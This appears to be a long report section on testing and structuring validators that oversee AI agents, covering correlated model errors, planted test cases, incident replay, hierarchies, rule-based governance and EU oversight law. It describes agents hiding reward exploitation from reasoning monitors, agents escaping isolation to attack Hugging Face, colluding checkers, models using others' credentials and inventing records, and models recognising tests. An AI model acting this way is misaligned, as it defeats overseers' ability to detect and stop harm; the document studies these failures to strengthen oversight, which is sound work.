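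### How similar the mistakes of AI systems are

An agent and its validator will inevitably share some errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the chance that a flaw gets past both as the agent's error rate times the validator's miss rate, plus the covariance between the two, which measures how much they rise and fall together from case to case.

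Suppose half of the agents' tasks are easy and half are hard. The agents make a flaw in 2 percent of the easy tasks and 18 percent of the hard ones, and the validator misses 2 percent of the flaws in easy tasks and 18 percent of those in hard ones. Overall, 1.64 percent of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If both rates were 10 percent on every task, which is their average here, the figure would be 1 percent. It is higher because the validator misses flaws most often on the hard tasks, where the agents make most of them. This happens even if the agents and the validator share no training and have no contact.

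Ghanem argues that a shared model makes the overlap worse, because a model tends to regard the patterns it often writes as normal. Verification standards usually define independence by organisation, based on whether the checker has separate staff, managers and money, so two firms can meet the definition while licensing the same model. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together, but nobody has yet measured all three roles at once.

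There are measurements for pairs of models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a score for how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. It builds on a simpler formula,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would agree on 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The newer score, called CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

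Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark answers that 39 models had written to exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models might both resemble the judges more and deserve higher marks, so the researchers allowed for accuracy, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a large Llama model as 67 percent correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent. A judge could produce this result without any preference for similar models, because it has little basis for marking an answer wrong if it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

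They also found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued since 2025, the shared part of the miss rate has grown, and an owner who replaces two old validators with two better ones may gain less than you would expect from their individual scores.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even closer agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the chance of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always said roughly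 50 percent would be about 0.5 too low on every "yes" and 0.5 too high on every "no", so their errors would correlate almost perfectly even if they shared no particular blind spot. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

The most concrete evidence comes from programs written separately to the same specification. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 people each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding systems running 23 models, which wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a first test then ran on a million random inputs.

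Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the programming language made little difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A validator that made the same mistake would probably have approved the code.

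Ron and colleagues still reduced failures by combining the programs in groups of three and taking the majority answer. The average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which two sound programs can easily outvote. Voting did not remove the shared faults, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. These results come from one unusually geometric specification, so the exact numbers may not apply to refunds or supplier orders.

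### What makes a second opinion different

Using a second validator from another developer probably avoids some shared flaws, but Ghanem points out that models from different developers learn from much of the same public text. It is better to measure the overlap in their errors than to infer it from who developed them. The owner can run each candidate and the main validator on the same 100 known bad actions and count the ones both miss.

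Suppose the main validator misses 10 of 100 bad actions. One candidate for a second validator also misses 10, including six that the main validator missed. Another misses 25, but only three of those are ones the main validator missed. Pairing the main validator with the less accurate candidate therefore lets three bad actions through instead of six, so that candidate may be the better choice as long as its false alarms are tolerable. Goel and colleagues found something similar in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model gained more from a weak model's labels on tasks where the two models differed more.

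Fixed rules and tests can differ from a model much more than another model does. If every model accepts a fake notice that a supplier has changed banks, a program that refuses payments to any account the owner hasn't confirmed will still block the payment, because its rule doesn't depend on the notice. But that rule covers only payments, and a test is independent only if its author was independent of the agents it checks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, a safety organisation, who warn that code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate. Reviewers and later agents then use them to decide what is normal, and an agent's blind spots can end up in the tests that should have caught them.

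The validators can also read different evidence. Two unrelated models may both approve a falsified transcript of a payment if that is all they read. A second copy of the same model could detect from the bank's records that the money went elsewhere, although it would still share the first copy's errors of judgement. Changing the model and changing the evidence address different causes of failure, so it makes sense to do both for the riskiest actions.

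People make different mistakes from models, but Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers make the same point about code review, where the agent explains what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept the stated purpose. Human reviewers also share biases with one another, so Ghanem doesn't assume that only people can provide independence. Other models, fixed tools and mathematical proofs can also provide it for the kinds of fault they cover.

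### What happens when verdicts feed into training

Training can turn a small weakness in a validator into a large one. An agent can learn to exploit the validator's mistakes and to leave its plans out of the reasoning that the validator reads.

In an invented example, an agent cheats 100 times during training, writing down its plan in 80 cases and staying silent about it in 20. The validator catches 90 percent of the written cases and 10 percent of the silent ones, or 74 in total. If the developer removes the reward whenever the validator raises an alarm, 26 cases still earn a reward, and 18 of those are silent, so training mostly reinforces silent cheating. If the next version cheats just as often, but silently in 18 of every 26 cases, the validator's recall falls from 74 to about 35 percent. The number of alarms also falls by more than half, which the developer could mistake for a drop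 in cheating.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it has seen something like this in agents that kept exploiting rewards but hid it in their reasoning. The company says it responds by leaving the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor fires and keeping the sample in the training data. The agent then gains nothing by hiding its reasoning from the monitor. But it also keeps any reward it earned by cheating, so the developer has to remove the incentive another way, such as by fixing the task or the program that scores it.

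Even if alarms don't affect the reward, they can still create some pressure on models to hide misconduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that alarms during training help the company decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. If a developer repeatedly dropped the runs with the most alarms, it might favour both models that behave well and models that hide their misconduct. This pressure should be much weaker than pressure from the reward, because a developer makes only a few such decisions in a run, whereas training assigns a reward to every attempt.

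Developers can also apply the pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which the models that scored agents during training could read the agents' chains of thought, or written reasoning. This happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and OpenAI discovered it only after building a system to detect such exposure and scanning earlier training runs. For three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, it happened in 8 percent of training episodes. The review examines the evidence that the exposure did not make the models harder to monitor. An owner who relies on a model's written reasoning would want the developer to disclose any such exposure.

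A company that only uses agents can create a milder version of the same problem. If the kitchen shop's owner rewrites the agents' instructions after every alarm until the alarms stop, the new instructions may have made the agents behave better or only made their misbehavior less explicit. To tell which, the owner needs a test whose results never guide the rewriting.

### Planting cases with known answers

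The most direct test is to give the validator actions that the owner knows are unacceptable and count how many it flags. If it catches 59 out of 59, the owner can be 95 percent confident that its recall is at least 95 percent, by the same calculation that sets a threshold from 59 clean examples. To support 99 percent recall at the same confidence, the validator must catch 299 out of 299. A test that allows one miss needs 93 cases to support 95 percent recall, and a test that allows two needs 124.

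The 59 cases have to be independent examples of the misconduct that matters. Fifty-nine rewordings of one fake invoice are closer to one case than to 59. If the owner wants the same assurance separately for five kinds of misconduct, the test needs 295 cases. Planting the cases in the agents' real work is better than handing them directly to the validator, because some real actions may never reach it. A planted payment could go to an account the company controls, so that the company loses no money if the payment goes through.

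Planted cases may also be easier than real ones. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the validator's miss rate on the agent's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the validator misses 16.4 percent of the agent's flaws but 10 percent of flaws spread evenly over all tasks, so the ratio is 1.64. A ratio well above 1 means that a test with unrelated flaws underestimates how often the validator misses the agent's flaws. Calculating the ratio requires a collection of the agent's own flaws found without using the validator, which may take a long time to assemble.

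Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. They found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted (86 percent), and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The real ones show that the systems could do more than recognise planted flaws, but recall can be calculated only for the planted ones, because nobody knows how many real ones the systems missed.

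A live agent may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look designed to test them. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent behaves in real use. An agent might behave better when it suspects a test, but in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. A validator might also learn to recognise staged cases, which would inflate its measured recall.

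OpenAI gets more varied cases by using auditor agents, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have provoked models into using other people's credentials and into inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the model chooses the misconduct itself, these cases should resemble its real failures more closely than scripted ones would. They also test whether OpenAI's safeguards detect the misconduct. However, if the auditor and the validator come from the same model family, the auditor may never test for the failures that both would overlook.

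### Replaying a recorded incident

After an incident, a company can run its current validator on the records to see when it would have raised an alert. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. NDTV Profit reports that, in this test, the strengthened monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes responders would have had enough time to stop the agents.

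The result shows that the new system can recognise at least one real attack in long, confusing transcripts. It is weaker evidence than a live test because OpenAI strengthened the system after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitor, whereas live agents might have changed course after a partial intervention. An alert in a replay doesn't have to compete with other alarms for a tired reviewer's attention. One incident is also a very small sample. By the calculation that gives 59 out of 59, catching one out of one supports a recall of only 5 percent or more. NDTV Profit likewise cautions that the replay does not establish that OpenAI would detect every similar incident in time.

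OpenAI's live detection in September, which took 15 minutes, is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had the transcript in advance. But if the monitors had missed other incidents that month, there might be no record of them.

An owner can make a replay more demanding by setting aside some incidents and never using them to improve the validator. The owner can also replay ordinary traffic from the surrounding weeks to see how many false alarms the validator would have raised alongside the real one. OpenAI has developed a way for a model to continue from a point in a real conversation while another model simulates its tools' responses. This would let the agents in a replay react to an intervention, although inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

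### Reviewing verdicts blind, and retesting after changes

People can also review a sample of actions without seeing the validator's verdict or the agent's explanation. This keeps their judgments independent and can reveal mistakes nobody thought to plant.

Blind review alone can't measure recall when misconduct is rare. In the running example, a validator with 90 percent recall wrongly approves 0.6 actions an hour out of about 59,400 approvals, or one in 99,000. A reviewer who checks 12 random approvals an hour would need about four years of full-time work to find one. The owner can find wrong approvals faster by concentrating review on risky kinds of action and on approvals close to the threshold.

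Planted cases mixed in with the real ones keep reviewers alert and measure how reliable they are. If reviewers catch only 15 of 20 planted cases, finding no problems in the real ones is weaker evidence that there are none. It also helps to have two people review some cases separately. If they often disagree about what the agent was allowed to do, the owner should clarify the rules before blaming the validator.

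A good test result goes out of date when the agents change. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a new model behaves differently from its first day, but the monitor keeps judging it by what was normal for the old one until somebody updates the rules. OpenAI also accepts that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The owner should therefore repeat the tests before a new model starts work, and after changing the validator's own model, its instructions or the agents' tools.

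The validator can also deteriorate through small decisions that each seem sensible, such as adding more exceptions to permissions or deleting monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. A rule that guards against something that happens once every two years on average has about a 61 percent chance of catching nothing in its first year, even if it works perfectly. Planting a case that should trigger the rule is a better test than waiting for a real one. The researchers worked from public descriptions of how AI companies work, so they identify ways that oversight could weaken but don't measure how often it does.

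### What outside reviewers can add

The people who build a validator tend to test it against the failures they had in mind. According to OpenAI's October description of its monitors, its own programme includes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has also had outsiders test its monitors. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of testing, from July 21 to August 11, by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. The two testers could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They focused on how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it, and they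 found several new weaknesses.

Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on July 21, so their results don't apply to the strengthened version OpenAI later used for the replay. The exercise still shows the value of giving reviewers access to the system. A reviewer who has only the company's own document, as METR had for Anthropic's risk report, can find gaps in the argument but can't look for an agent whose actions never reach the monitor.

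Outside reviewers are organisationally independent, which Ghanem considers insufficient. If they search the company's code and transcripts with the same models the company uses, they may miss some of the same problems. An owner who hires a reviewer could ask which models the reviewer uses and request at least some tests that don't depend on a model.

### Where the chain of checkers can end

Each of these tests depends on some other judgement. Someone has to decide which planted cases are bad, and whether the blind reviewer or the validator is right when they disagree. A second validator could check the first, but it would need a checker too. A longer chain of similar models doesn't solve the problem because, by the formula for common causes, the 3 percent of misses they share passes through every level.

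A mathematical proof can end the chain for some software, because a small program can check each step mechanically. But the proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong or unclear. In the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues decided which programs had failed by comparing them with a reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. The specification was unclear in two places, where it allowed two ways to calculate an angle that gave different answers in very close cases. Some programs were counted as failures there because they used a different method from the reference program. Further comparison with the reference program could not have shown which method the specification's writers wanted.

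For this reason, Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the specification should require, taking responsibility for the outcome, and stopping the system when all its internal checks may be compromised. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's November account of its safeguards. A committee has the authority to stop a project, but it will inherit the validator's mistakes if all the evidence it receives has passed through the validator. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's layered monitoring of coding agents. Such reviewers also need to read some of the original records, including unflagged ones.

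Evidence from outside the system can end the chain without adding another opinion. The owner of the kitchen shop can check the refunds the validator approved against the bank statement, and the supplier orders against a count of the kettles in the warehouse. Neither source shares the validator's flaws. The count would have exposed the kettle loop even if every model had judged each order reasonable, though only after deliveries had started to arrive.

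Many harms leave no such trace. When an agent copies a customer list, the original is still there, and a backdoor in the payment software may do nothing for a year. The owner can't detect these harms by counting stock, and has to rely on planted test cases, on checkers that miss different things, and on keeping someone available who can stop the agents without the validator's approval.

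## Dividing the work among several validators

A second validator helps with shared errors only if it judges the same actions as the first. If one validator takes all the payments and the other takes all the code, each payment is still checked by only one validator. Before dividing a shared validator's work, the owner should identify what is wrong with the validator.

Load alone is seldom a good reason to divide the work among different validators. The 100 copies of the six-second validator in the running example all apply the same rules, and the company can rent more copies without writing a second set of rules. Delay is a better reason if it comes from the check itself and not from a queue. A validator that spends a minute on the history behind each payment is too slow for a customer waiting for a reply, so a quicker one could check the customer messages. Dividing the work may also help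 when wrong verdicts cluster in one kind of work, because the validator probably lacks the knowledge that work requires. It may judge refunds well but misjudge which discounts are legal in Germany. If the agents belong to different owners, the work may have to be divided, because the kettle supplier won't send its transcripts to the shop's validator.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | What it can detect | Main cost | How it fails |
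|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, in which validators report to higher validators | Problems within a group, and across groups if the reports mention them | Extra levels of validators | Each level loses some of what matters |
| Parallel validators, one for each domain | Faults that take expertise to recognise | Separate rules, tests and thresholds | Harm that spans two domains |
| Agents checking one another | Faults that a colleague with the same context would notice | Time away from the agents' own work | Shared blind spots and collusion |
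| Rules enforced on the environment | Any forbidden event, whichever agent causes it | Working out the rules in advance | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |

An owner whose validator lacks local knowledge can use a separate validator for each domain, but each one must be tested separately. Certifying a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent takes 29,956 clean examples, so five domains need about 150,000. Domain validators would miss the kettle loop too, because it spans two domains. An agent might also describe an action in a way that sends it to a more lenient validator. Routing actions by the tool the agent calls is safer.

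The agents can check one another's actions, since they already know the work. Suppose each action in the running example needs approval from two other agents, and each check takes six seconds. Every agent then spends 12 minutes of each hour on checking. If software picks the checkers at random and 50 of the 1,000 agents are colluding, both checkers of a colluder's action will also be colluders about once in 420 actions. In a group like the one in the Hugging Face incident, where about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, both checkers of an attacker's action would be attackers about a third of the time. Even honest checkers may miss the problem. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor, and that several supervisors may start to follow one another's judgments.

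Rules on the environment don't require anyone to judge the agents. If the shop's software refuses any price below cost, it stops the losses from the kettle loop whatever the agents' reasons were. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest several such rules for markets where agents trade. A circuit breaker would slow or pause the agents when transactions suddenly become more frequent or one group takes up an unusual share of the resources. Agents would pay a fee to add text to a shared database, and the fee would be higher the more the text repeated what was already there, because clutter makes the database worse for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues would hide and vary the triggers because they expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold.

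### What a hierarchy loses on the way up

If each validator oversees 10 subordinates, 10,000 agents require four levels of validators, with 1,000 at the bottom, then 100, then 10, then one. If each oversees 100, they require two levels, with 100 validators at the bottom and one above them. If each level keeps 95 percent of what matters, 81 percent (0.95⁴) gets through four levels and 90 percent (0.95²) gets through two.

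The flatter hierarchy is better only if a validator can handle ten times as many subordinates almost as well. It loses its advantage if its levels keep less than about 90 percent each. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour, a validator with 10 subordinates has 600 actions to check every hour, which is the most one copy can check. A validator with 100 subordinates has 6,000. It could run ten copies, but each copy would read only a tenth of the group's work, and different copies might check the pricing and stock agents.

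Hierarchies are weakest against harm that involves agents in different groups. In the taller hierarchy, 90 percent of all pairs of agents have no common supervisor below the top. If the evidence of harm is split between two such agents, both halves must reach the top, and the chance of that is about 66 percent if the losses are independent. If it is split among five agents, the chance is 36 percent. The owner can reduce the loss by grouping agents that deal with one another and by including counts as well as verdicts in reports, as with the vote splits earlier. Serious alarms could also go straight to the top. If this recovered half of the alarms lost between levels, about 91 percent would get through instead of 81 percent.

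Economists have used the same arithmetic to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that a manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels, and each level loses some control. In the simplest version of the model, output is

(a·s)ᵐ,

where s is the number of subordinates per manager, m the number of levels of managers and a the share that survives each level. With s = 10, m = 4 and a = 0.95, 10,000 workers produce only as much as 8,145 would without the loss. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that Williamson had in mind experiments where people pass a message along a chain. Details disappear even though each person believes they have passed on everything important.

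Williamson also considered managers who lose more control as they take on more subordinates, using the formula a = exp(−k·s²). Under this formula, a manager who keeps 95 percent of control with 10 subordinates would keep 0.6 percent with 100. Mookherjee notes that the model's predictions about the shape of large firms seem to depend on this particular formula, so the 0.6 percent is not an estimate for real firms. But it shows how much the case for a flat hierarchy depends on how quickly a manager's attention runs out, which an owner would have to measure.

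*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) models a firm whose employees work less when the level directly above is less likely to check them. A tall hierarchy can make these checks as likely as a short one can. The height of the hierarchy therefore doesn't limit the firm's size if employees can't tell when a supervisor is monitoring them, but it may if they can tell.

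This is only partly reassuring for AI validators. Surprise checks can keep a supervisor from shirking, but Williamson's chain of messages loses details even when everyone is trying hard. A model that overlooks a clue seems closer to this kind of loss than to shirking. Calvo and Wellisz also assumed that supervisors report honestly. Surprise checks with planted cases are still worthwhile at every level, because they measure how much each level loses, and small improvements compound. If each of the four levels kept 99 percent instead of 95 percent, the chain would pass on 96 percent.

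Anthropic had mixed results when it added a supervising agent to a small business run by Claude. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude first ran an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive, and the results at its own offices were much better. But at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The supervising agent did not prevent those losses, and it is unclear how much it helped at Anthropic's offices because Anthropic changed several things at once.

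### Checking the rules instead of the agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, claim that overseers can avoid most of this work by checking a set of rules and penalties instead of the agents themselves. Their governance graph, G = (Q, E, δ), consists of the set Q of standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, the set E of permitted moves between them, and a function δ that gives an agent's next standing from its current one and an observed signal. A machine-readable manifest states each rule and the penalty for breaking it. A governance engine enforces the rules through an oracle, which looks for violations in logs and messages, and a controller, which imposes the penalties.

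In the kitchen shop, a first sale below cost might move the pricing agent from active to warned. A second might suspend its power to change prices for a day, after which the agent would become active again.

The claim about the number of checks compares two totals. Checking N agents directly takes one check per agent and one per pair, or N + N(N − 1)/2, which grows with the square of N. Checking the graph takes |Q|²·P checks, where |Q| is the number of standings and P is the number of settings for each move, such as what triggers it and how long it lasts. The company checks the graph once, however many agents it has, and then only tracks each agent's standing, which adds N. The table assumes four standings and four settings for each move.

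| Agents | Checking agents and pairs | Checking the graph and tracking agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,064 |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 10,064 |

The arithmetic is right, but the two columns count different things. The middle column assumes that every agent deals with every other. If each deals with only ten others, there are five pairs per agent, so checking 10,000 agents and their pairs takes 60,000 checks, and the total grows linearly with the number of agents. The last column counts checking each agent's standing but not deciding whether any of its 60 actions an hour broke a rule.

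Some violations also show up only when agents are compared with each other. To find two sellers among 1,000 who are fixing prices together, the oracle may have to compare 499,500 pairs of price records, so its work again grows with the square of the number of agents. A rule about the average price would take less computation to enforce, but two colluders would hardly move the average.

Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a sound graph: its standings must cover all the behaviour that matters, its moves must follow reliably from observable signals, and its penalties must exceed what an agent gains by breaking the rules. These conditions are easiest to meet when the rules are complete and applying them takes no judgement, as with a rule against pricing below cost. But no simple signal can show whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" includes the branches on the server.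 The oracle would need a model to decide that, which would make it a shared validator with its own recall and false alarm rate.

The oracle's mistakes would then affect the penalties. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a well-behaved agent in the running example gets 0.6 false alarms an hour. If each false alarm moves the agent one step from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, it is suspended after five hours on average, unless good conduct restores its standing sooner. Missed violations weaken the penalties. If the oracle catches half of all violations, a penalty has to exceed $10,000 to outweigh a gain of $5,000. If it catches 9 percent, as a validator with 90 percent recall and 10 percent coverage does, the penalty has to exceed about $55,600.

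The proof that penalties work covers only the case where one agent breaks the rules while all the others comply, so it doesn't rule out agents breaking them together. As with Ray's bonuses, it is also unclear whether a language model would respond to a fine. Suspension doesn't depend on the agent's response, because the software stops the agent from acting. The graph therefore seems more dependable for controlling permissions than for creating incentives.

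Pierucci and colleagues want agents to be able to read the manifest, but Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring from them. An owner can do both by publishing the rules and penalties while keeping secret the validator's thresholds and which actions it samples.

### When the agents belong to different owners

When the shop's stock agent orders from the supplier's sales agent, each firm has only one side's transcript. Reid and colleagues write that the controls move beyond the deploying organisation's reach and towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

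Tomašev and colleagues describe what that infrastructure might include. They think general intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone, and they want to govern the market in which such agents would trade. Each agent, and any agents it creates, would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, which a central directory would tie to the owner's verified legal identity. A shared log would record transactions and decisions. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next.

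Fingerprints could also let firms keep their transcripts private. The supplier could put only a transcript's fingerprint in the shared log. If something went wrong, the supplier could show the transcript to an investigator both firms trust, who could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it. But a fingerprint can't prove that the original transcript was accurate. And if nobody reads the transcripts until a firm complains, a price loop between two firms could run until one of them noticed its losses.

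The supplier also needs to know that the stock agent has authority to spend the shop's $5,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority was valid. If a junior employee set up the agent without permission, the supplier's software might accept its credentials anyway. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company, and machine-readable legal terms that software applies whenever an agent acts.

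Some disputes would still need a judge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should deposit money before it takes on a high-stakes task, and lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. An AI judge could also decide whether work meets its contract before the payment goes through. Firms that may not trust one another would share these validators, so Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide the judges and strict assessments of how well they perform.

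Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, add that open networks need common protocols and some way to vet the tools and other resources that agents use. Another safeguard is to keep the agents' market partly separate from the ordinary economy. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), complete separation would make the market useless, and partial separation always leaves some risk that a crisis among the agents will spread. The kitchen shop, for example, needs real kettles and must pay for them with real money.

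### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

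EU lawmakers have postponed these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They also explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not all of them are high-risk. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that decides who gets into a university would probably be high-risk, but the kitchen shop's agents probably wouldn't be.

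Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents per overseer. One person in charge of all 1,000 agents in the running example would have 0.06 seconds for each action, too little to watch them in any ordinary sense. That person could at most make sure that the monitoring works, that alarms reach somebody and that the agents stop when told to. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to operate largely without people.

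Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that disclosure duties don't adequately deal with responsibility split among several firms, which they describe as a problem of many hands. One firm may train the model, another may build an agent with it, and a third may deploy the agent. The person at the third firm who has to understand the agent's limits depends on what the other two disclose.

Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability does not excuse the people who deploy it. In their reading of the case law, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about. Published incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible damage, so a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may test what counts as adequate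 protection. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

### Whether the validators need a centre

Bisconti and colleagues argue that control can no longer rely on central monitoring. In their view, human authority over a large group of agents is delayed, indirect and partial even when people are nominally in charge. Agents that communicate mostly with one another may also use words in ways that outsiders can't interpret, even with complete logs. They conclude that control must take the form of "distributed resilience", where the network detects, absorbs and corrects problems through its own communication.

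This is persuasive for routine errors. If the stock agent gives the wrong delivery date, the agent that receives the date can often correct it long before a report would reach the top of a hierarchy.

But agents can correct one another only if they have the right standard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face held one another to a check that did not exist in their test, and only someone who knew the real rules and was reading the group's messages could have corrected them. The agents also can't decide for themselves what the network's owners want. Bisconti and colleagues themselves call for an explicit separation of authority among supervisors, which somebody has to set up. All five later helped write *Institutional AI*, in which one public set of rules applies to every agent.

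Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market would need some central enforcement, and they warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. Whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. It therefore makes sense to centralise as little as possible. Local validators can judge individual actions, and the centre can keep the common standard, the shared record and the power to stop everything.

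The owners could also divide control of the centre among three overseers. All three would have to agree to loosen a rule, but any one of them could pause the agents. If each overseer independently had a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance of all three being captured would be 0.1 percent. There would be more stoppages, though, because a single mistaken overseer could halt every agent.
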